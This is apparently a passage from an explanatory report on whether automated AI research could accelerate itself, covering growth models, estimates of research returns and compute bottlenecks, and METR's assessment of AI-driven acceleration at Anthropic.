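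If β is positive and the number of researchers is fixed, growth always slows. Jones explained steady technological growth by the continuing rise in the number of researchers. If that number grows at a rate n, the growth rate g of technology can stay constant only when the extra effort offsets the extra difficulty, which means λn = βg, or g = (λ/β)n. The ratio λ/β is called the *returns to research effort*. At a ratio of 0.5, a research workforce that grows by 4% a year sustains technological growth of 2% a year.

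Now let AI systems do all the research. If A is efficiency and K is a fixed stock of computing power, the number of AI researchers is L = K·A, because doubling the efficiency doubles the number of copies that the same computers can run. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, used this step in 1985. Substituting it into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·(K·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·K^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

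This is the simple equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Each gain in efficiency adds researchers, which raises the exponent by λ, and uses up some of the easier ideas, which lowers it by β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

The symbol r has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent called p here, while Chan and colleagues use it for the returns to research effort, λ/β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the returns are 1.5. Each quantity exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. Estimates of λ/β for AI research are uncertain enough to fall on either side of 1.

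The derivation leaves out human researchers, limits on the computers and data available for experiments, and any ceiling on A. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked such equations against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than the growth considered here, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers there are.

### One starting point, three exponents

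A small difference in p eventually matters enormously. Suppose that A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, so k = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. For any p other than 1, the solution is

A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |
| 4.55 | 32 | 148 | vertical asymptote |

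With p = 0.8, the system is 32 times as efficient after 4.55 years, but its growth rate has halved. With p = 1.2, the first doubling takes about seven months, and each doubling after that takes 13% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 4.55 years, much as the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2.

The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. After one year they differ by less than a third, and measurements of AI efficiency are far rougher than that. When Ho and colleagues estimated the yearly gain from three families of models, their estimates ranged from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. The choice of scale adds to the difficulty. For almost the first three years of the p = 1.2 case, an analyst tracking ln A would find that a 1% rise in ln A went with a rise of less than 1% in its speed. The process would seem likely to fade on that scale, although the asymptote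 would still come after 4.55 years.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The equation would stop fitting before the asymptote, just as exponential growth stops fitting a population that runs out of food. It could still fit well for years and over a very large range of A.

He also shows that acceleration need not lead to an asymptote even in this kind of equation. For a general rule dA/dt = f(A), each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

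t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

taken from the starting value of A upwards. There is an asymptote only if this integral is finite. For p = 1.2 it comes to 1/(0.2k), or 4.55 years. But if f(A) = A·ln A, the integral is infinite. A then grows as an exponential of an exponential, faster than any ordinary exponential, and still has a finite value on every date. That might happen if the contribution of each AI researcher rose slightly with the total number, because they learned from one another. The range of such functions is narrow, however, and it would not matter much if improvement really were continuous.

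### Improvement comes in steps

A better training method helps with further research only after someone has used it to train a model, tested the model and put it to work. Ord calls the time for one full cycle of these steps the *generation time*. A differential equation leaves out this delay and treats every gain as beginning to speed up research at once.

We can rerun the p = 1.2 example with a fixed generation time of half a year. In each round, A gains half a year's progress at the speed set by its value at the start of the round:

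Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + ½·k·Aₙ^1.2

Starting from A = 1, this gives 1.55, 2.48, 4.11, 7.11, 12.9, 24.7, 50.4, 111 and 268 over nine steps, or 4.5 years. In the continuous model, A has passed five billion by then. Part of the gap arises because the stepped version compounds less often and so begins more slowly. But even if we enlarge the steps so that the first one multiplies A by √3, which would triple it in a year if repeated, A reaches only about 2,000 after nine steps.

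Growth accelerates in the stepped version. The first round adds 55% to A and the ninth adds 141%, and the doubling time falls from 9.5 months to 4.7, while the generation time stays at six months. By any given date the system has completed a finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, so A is always finite. A shrinking doubling time therefore indicates faster-than-exponential growth, but it cannot show that there is an asymptote ahead.

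An asymptote would require the rounds themselves to get shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the gain it produces. Ord's theorem states that A has a vertical asymptote if and only if

Σ Tₙ converges, and Σ ΔAₙ diverges to +∞

The first condition means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord calls it the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner must cover infinitely many ever-smaller distances. The second, the boundlessness condition, means that the total gain from all the rounds has no upper limit.

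Both conditions must hold, and exceeding one does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the rounds last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on. Their lengths approach zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. It takes 12,367 rounds to fill ten years, and enough further rounds would fill any longer period. There is therefore no asymptote, however large the gain per round. If the lengths shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Even gains that shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on would then produce an asymptote, because their sum has no limit.

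Solomonoff's version of the explosion meets both conditions. He imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers and therefore work twice as fast themselves. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. But suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because factories have to build the chips. After four years, speed would then be 64 times its starting value rather than infinite, and it would keep doubling every month, which is still more than a 4,000-fold gain per year.

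Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a new way to make chips takes decades, and a better method for the main phase of training takes months. An agent can rewrite the harness around a fixed model in seconds, but such short loops cover only a small part of what makes AI research better and would probably soon stop producing gains. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's control run soon levelled off, although each round took only a few hours.

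He thinks it plausible that a future explosion would go through several phases. Progress would begin as an exponential at the pace of human research. Its growth rate would then rise as AI systems took over more of the work and shortened the generation time. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would again be exponential, but much faster, until A neared a ceiling. A company going through these phases might be in danger even if growth had no vertical asymptote, because research running ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year.

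Ord gives no estimate of how far generation times could fall. His theorem covers one loop at a time, while a real company runs many loops of different lengths at once. Because both conditions concern infinitely many rounds, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an asymptote without further assumptions. Ord considers evidence about current returns relevant but limited, and suggests that regulators could require companies to report their generation times.

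### When the feedback itself changes

The standard equation gives every loop one fixed exponent. Cunningham and colleagues replace it with a sum of loops whose strength can change. They describe each link between two quantities by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in one that follows a 1% change in the other. The strength of a loop is the product of its links, and the total is the sum over all loops. In their basic model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

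(effect of efficiency on discovery) + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on discovery) > 1

The first term is 1 − β in Jones's notation. Suppose it is 0.5, that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and that a 1% gain in capability raises the speed of discovery by 0.4%. The total is 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3, and progress accelerates. If experiments then have to wait for computers and the 0.4 drops to 0.2, the total falls to 0.9 and the acceleration ends. The scale chosen for capability does not affect the total, because a scale that doubled the 2 would also halve the 0.4.

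These changing links make temporary "growth spurts" likely. Suppose that training a model involves two jobs, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can speed up only one of them. Progress on that job may be very fast, but even if it came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double because the other job would still need as much as before. Acceleration could also stay confined to some abilities. AI systems might become much better at making algorithms efficient, which is enough to keep the loop going, without a similar gain in most other work. Other effects could speed up improvement. For example, better AI can earn money that buys more computers, which adds a feedback loop that the standard equation lacks.

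Because the links can change, a total above 1 today may not still be above 1 next year. Cunningham and colleagues also write their condition in continuous time. The condition can indicate that growth is accelerating, but Ord's objection about steps applies to their strict definition of an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, brings the delay into the equation and looks at what happens to a small gain. Imagine two identical research programmes, one of which gets slightly ahead. Either its lead feeds back into its research and grows, or the lead fades because the programme in front has already moved on to harder problems. Which of these happens depends on one number:

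R = χa/σ

The *gain* a is how much an increase in capability could raise the productivity of later research. A fraction χ of this gain survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system. *Hardening*, σ, is how much harder the same increase makes further progress. Suppose one unit of capability could raise research productivity at a rate of 30%, half of this survives, and hardening lowers productivity at a rate of 10%. Then R = 0.5 × 0.3/0.1 = 1.5, and small leads grow. If hardening were 20%, R would be 0.75 and small leads would shrink.

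The system is self-amplifying when R is above 1. Burtsev measures capability as the logarithm of how cheaply a system can do a fixed set of research tasks. If this measure equals ln A and there is no delay, his equation becomes the standard one, with χa in place of λ and σ in place of β. R is then the same as λ/β, the returns to research effort. (Burtsev uses the letters r, β and λ for other things.) The advantage of his version is that it splits the feedback into parts that a company might measure separately. For example, AI systems could produce excellent research ideas, but R could still be low because human reviewers had time to check only a few.

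Speed and self-amplification are separate in this model. Extra staff or computers speed up all research, as a larger k does in the standard equation, but do not in themselves change R. A company can therefore advance quickly while its R is below 1. Its R can also rise above 1 without any visible change, because leads grow very slowly when R is just above that threshold.

Let τ be the delay before a gain improves the research. A lead can grow by at most a factor of R in each period of length τ, however fast the research itself goes. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, a lead can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. Cutting the delay to three months would raise that limit to about fivefold. This agrees with Ord's result, because with a fixed delay growth can accelerate but can't become infinite in a finite time.

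Burtsev then assumes that each research approach has a limit and that progress gets harder without bound as capability nears that limit. Under these assumptions, R must eventually fall below 1, so self-amplification is temporary unless a new approach moves the limit. His simulations use an arbitrary scale on which present capability is 0 and the limit is 1. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning competence across a wide range of tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Only the gain a differs between runs, and the delay is always half a year.

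| Gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In the second run, feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years even though R never comes near 1, so feedback can matter without R crossing 1. The later threshold moves much more than the earlier one because the effects accumulate. These dates are not forecasts. Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys and chose the positions of the two thresholds, the shape of the limit, and gains that would produce contrasting outcomes. He reports that no direct measurements exist for the gain, the surviving share or the hardening.

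The model can also include several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose that each of two laboratories has R = 0.8 from its own work and gains 0.3 from the other's advances. A small lead shared by both then reproduces at 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the pair is self-amplifying although neither laboratory would be so alone. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three open laboratories in this position went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three secretive ones, even though the open laboratories put in 20% less effort. The numbers are again invented, but the two-laboratory arithmetic shows that R measured inside a single company could be below 1 while R for the industry as a whole was above it.

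## The quantities that decide between acceleration and slowdown

Five quantities largely determine whether automated AI research would speed itself up or slow down. They are the returns to research effort, the computing power that experiments need, the supply of data and checkable feedback, the share of tasks that AI systems cannot do, and the time taken by steps that nobody can speed up. Researchers have numerical estimates for the first two and mostly arguments for the rest.

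### Returns to research effort

In Jones's equation, the returns to research effort are λ/β, where λ measures the effect of extra researchers and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Fully automated research accelerates when this ratio is above 1.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated λ/β for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of new papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort and existing estimates of how fast software had improved as the output, then fitted Jones's equation to these data. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Only the estimate for language models was fairly clearly above 1, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields began at 0.73 and 0.38.

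Their second method used OpenAI's staff numbers and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. In natural logarithms, computing grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85, and the efficiency of language models by 1.1, which means that efficiency tripled each year. Computing took about two thirds of the research money, so total research input grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives returns of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

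Both methods leave out ideas from elsewhere. For example, the "residual connections" in language models, which are shortcuts between the layers of a network, owe much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than company research, so including it would raise the estimated returns. Chan and colleagues point to an error in the other direction, which arises because software and computing power grew together. The estimates may count gains that only larger computers made possible as gains from better software.

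Chan and colleagues nevertheless use the first set of estimates to work out how fast progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent trends suggest, the nine together take

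4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The timing depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If we halve both numbers, the returns stay the same, but the time increases from 17 months to about 32. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should push λ below 1. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of computing power or data.

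### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If careful thought can replace many experiments, extra researchers remain useful even when the number of computers is fixed, but if every idea needs a large experiment, they have to wait for machines. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits what the two can produce together.

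Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 suggests that labour and computing can easily replace each other.

The answer reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest current models instead of raw computing power. Models grew so quickly that an experiment of this size became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies did not replace experiments with staff. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments. Automation would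 then produce an explosion only if software progress could already explode with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find "fairly implausible".

Whitfill and Wu cannot tell from their data which version is right. They had only 27 observations, one per company and year, and no yearly record of how each company divided its computing between research and training. They therefore took the split that a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024, one part research to three parts training, and applied it to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for the same company and year, 90% of research and development (R&D) computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would matter little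 if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed, their second estimate could be badly wrong.

A σ below 1 still leaves room for a large speed-up. In the post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson works through a case equivalent to σ = 0.83, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A σ of exactly 1 sets no upper limit on the pace but can still prevent lasting acceleration. Ho and Whitfill calculate that their estimates of the returns would then fall by two thirds, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 to a range of 0.4 to 0.6, because computing accounts for two thirds of the research input and would stay fixed.

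Some improvements also work well only in large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that a few of these improvements may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. If so, automated researchers with a fixed stock of computers would have less left to discover than past trends imply. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research could improve these predictions.

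### Data and checkable feedback

There is no agreed estimate of how far data limits progress. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers now get around this shortage by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass a check. Much of AI research suits this approach, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. In biology, by contrast, checking a result may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

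The Epoch AI article suggests that better data may account for most past software progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering web text to give only a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about the practice tasks that developers use in the later stages of training, because AI systems could help design them. There are hardly any public figures on what companies spend on data, so both expectations are hard to test.

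Uneven feedback could also confine acceleration to the abilities that AI research needs. Suppose the research loop has a strength of 1.2, but each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the effect of efficiency on broader abilities by 0.3%. The total in Cunningham and colleagues' condition for broader abilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so AI research would accelerate but those abilities would not. The numbers are invented, but many capable coding systems alongside slow progress in work that is harder to check would fit this pattern.

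### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, and that people have to do 10 days of the work themselves. If the tasks must follow one another and AI systems do the rest instantly, the project still takes 10 days. It can therefore never go more than ten times as fast. In general, if people keep a share h of the work and the rest becomes s times faster, the overall speed-up is

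1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share of work left to people | Other work 10 times faster | Other work 100 times faster | Other work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Making the AI systems faster soon stops helping, and reducing the share of work done by humans helps much more. If that share halves every year, the maximum speed-up doubles every year. A company might also raise the maximum by moving staff from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, if adding people gets those tasks done sooner.

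In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several connected research sectors. Automation in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if the automation of tasks "advances sufficiently fast". In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years.

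This shows that a permanent human share is a strong assumption, but not how fast the share will shrink. The simulation begins with software research already fully automated, which is the most disputed point. Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest. Evidence on individual skills is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly and another that found weaknesses in judgment and execution.

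### Steps that take a fixed time

Even if AI systems can do every task, some tasks still take time. A large training run can last three months or more, and its later calculations depend on its earlier ones. If a development cycle consists of three months of research and three months of training, doing the research instantly only halves the cycle. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could get around this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training efficient enough that a shorter run gives the same result. They have no direct evidence of how much either can help.

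Even large numbers of researchers cannot always shorten such a sequence. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of expert research. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, though this figure could be about ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

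In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models are wrong to treat every extra researcher as useful. He adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise this ceiling. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, an explosion takes longer. If it rises even more slowly, growth might become faster without accelerating indefinitely.

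AIs that do research may be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling considerably, perhaps in one large jump. But copies of the same model have similar biases. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr together. Developers could make the copies more varied, but nobody has measured how much that would help.

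### Does the present feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available numbers into a rough test of today's feedback. Progress sustains its own acceleration, without more people or computers, if

(returns to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

They set the first factor at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental computing had all roughly tripled each year. They set the last factor at 6.5 because multiplying training computing by about 2.7 goes with a gain of 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and they assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more computing. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each ECI point must add more than about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus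 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual productivity gain per point is estimated at no more than about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. The strength of the whole loop is then 6.5 × (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

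The result is sensitive to numbers that remain in dispute. Staff may overestimate their gains, and the fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model from the one that supplies the 16 points. In a METR survey of technical workers, people reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. On the other side, Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that efficiency across all AI software grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still triples, that would raise the returns to research from 1 to about 2.1. Repeating the calculation with these values gives the following loop strengths:

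| Gain in productivity | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Three of the four combinations are below 1. The fourth uses both high numbers and is probably too high, because productivity gains for staff do not increase the computing available for experiments. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If so, the returns to research would be lower, though Cunningham and colleagues think this spending is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

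They also describe how to calculate the middle factor from spending, by multiplying the share of the R&D budget that a company spends on running AI models by a number for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates of that second number from 2023 data range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its R&D budget on running models to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 it would need more than the whole budget. The 2023 data may be out of date, and there are almost no public figures for the spending share.

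It therefore seems unlikely that self-sustaining acceleration was under way during the period Cunningham and colleagues measured. But an average over 16 points would hide a recent rise, and they believe the effect per point is increasing. They don't rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

### The case for friction

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a broad case against runaway improvement. He accepts that AI systems already help to improve AI, and expects them to automate much of the engineering and some basic research. But he argues that each round of self-improvement loses some of the gain, and that adding agents and computers increases the losses.

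According to Lambert, the research that agents can automate usually has a single score, such as a model's prediction error, but a leading model has to satisfy many aims at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers must gain without damaging other abilities. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, software that searches for better model designs, but it never changed his job. One researcher can benefit greatly from three or four agents and perhaps from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem, and he expects people to keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of computers.

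He also cites Paul Allen, Microsoft's co-founder, who argued that understanding intelligence becomes harder as science advances. Allen pointed to a peak in patents per person between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are weak evidence because they also depend on law and business habits, but the estimates of β support the more general point that ideas get harder to find.

The objection is strongest when the losses multiply. If a gain passes through five steps and each keeps 80% of it, only about a third remains. A loop that would have a strength of 2 without these losses falls to 0.66 and fades, but one that would have a strength of 4 falls to 1.3 and accelerates. Whether a loop accelerates therefore depends on how strong the feedback would be without friction, as well as on the friction itself.

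A reader of an earlier Interconnects essay commented that AI could greatly speed up research even if research does not depend entirely on coding and efficient computing. AI systems would only have to beat people at AI research as a whole, and much faster labour would have to accelerate that research. This answers the objection about narrow tasks only if such systems arrive. Lambert doubts that they will soon replace the intuition of the best researchers, and the argument depends mainly on that judgment. His forecast that progress will look "more linear than exponential" also means little without a stated measure of progress.

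### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

AI companies hold most of the missing data. Researchers elsewhere can run some experiments, but testing whether a method works in the largest models requires enough computers to train one.

| Quantity | Useful measurement | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort | Yearly gains in efficiency, and spending on staff, experiments and running AI models | AI companies |
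| Computing for experiments | Progress by teams with randomly assigned computing budgets, and tests of small-scale results in large models | AI companies; outside researchers for small models |
| Data and feedback | Controlled comparisons that change the data and algorithms separately | AI companies and outside researchers; data suppliers for spending figures |
| Tasks that resist automation | A record of which research tasks still need people, and for how long | AI companies |
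| Steps of fixed time | The length of each development step, and progress by different numbers of agents over the same period | AI companies for the steps; outside researchers for the agents |

Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of agents to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. As an easier way to start on the question of computing power, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

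## Evidence of acceleration inside AI companies

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, researchers from METR, the organisation that introduced the time horizon, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic let them examine company records for the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The first conclusion has much better support than the second, and neither shows that improvement could keep accelerating without more staff or computers.

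### What METR examined

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the data it received from Anthropic, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, the volume of code, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 staff and often met the two Anthropic researchers it thought knew most about measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it tokens and access to their models.

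METR's team did not expect to find much acceleration. Research normally gets harder as it advances, so a large speed-up would probably require an unusual increase in some input. Most of the team changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, although some disagreement remained. A finding that contradicts the team's expectations deserves some extra weight, but outsiders can check little of it. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public must rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

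Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress. McCandlish's reason is serious, but it means the best evidence on self-improvement may stay private for as long as it is useful to competitors.

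### Estimating a change of pace

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The simplest way to look for a change of pace in such scores is to fit a line with one bend in it:

score = a + b₁t + (b₂ − b₁) × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is time and t₀ is the date of the bend. The last term is zero before t₀, so the score rises by b₁ points a year until then and by b₂ points a year afterwards. The acceleration is the ratio b₂/b₁, which would be about 1.9 if models gained 13 points a year before the bend and 25 points a year after it.

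METR's estimate is also 1.9, with the bend in October 2025 and a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. The ratio depends on the earlier slope as much as on the recent one. In the example, if the true earlier slope had been 16 points a year, the same recent progress would give a ratio of only 1.6. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

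A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one because it has more freedom to follow chance variations, so a good fit alone does not show that the pace changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers fit several kinds of curve to part of the data and compare how well each predicts the rest. In April 2026, three of the four measures Epoch AI tested showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

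Anthropic's trend is harder to estimate because it is based on few models, so one or two strong ones can change the result considerably. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1 point above the line. Opus 4.7 did not directly affect Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration, because the method counts only models that set a new record.

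Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR had scores for three recent models that Anthropic had not released, whose training ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October. thezvi points out that these models continue along the steeper line, which rules out the reading that Mythos was a single jump and that the earlier pace then resumed. The public models alone would allow that reading.

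| Estimated speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | AECI growth at Anthropic since October 2025, including unreleased models |
| 1.7 times | Anthropic's earlier estimate in its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR's range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.4 times | METR's estimate with other companies' models added |
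| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | METR's overall judgment of progress on well-defined tasks |

The third and fourth rows show that the confidence interval leaves out part of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) singles out both rows as important limitations. The interval covers random variation under one method of analysis but not the choice of method, and one reasonable choice almost removes the acceleration.

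The interval also does not account for the choice of tasks. The AECI favours problems whose answers are easy to check, and AI systems may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to judge. METR also gives reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world effects.

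### How much of the change comes from AI

METR estimates that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure it reached partly by ruling out other causes. METR is confident that computing power did not cause the change, because the computing power Anthropic used to train its models was growing no faster than before, and steady growth in computing power would produce steady progress rather than acceleration.

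Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a single research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think any of them could explain why it lasted. That left Anthropic's heavy use of its own models as the leading explanation. METR believes that AI's share of the effect grew over time and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

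The 80% refers to the *increase* in pace. Suppose the pace doubled, from 1 to 2, and the contributions of the different causes add up. AI then supplied 0.8 of the increase, so the pace without AI would have been 1.2, and AI would have multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.2 for AI if the pace rose to 1.3 times its earlier level, and about 2.1 if it tripled.

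This attribution is much weaker than the measurement of the slope. METR had no comparable group of researchers working without AI, so it had to judge what would have happened without it. Ruling out other causes also works only if the list of them is complete, and several small causes can together have a large effect. Readers cannot check the list because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning.

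Staff reports only weakly support the attribution. In informal polls on the company's Slack, people using the best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not translate directly into a faster company.

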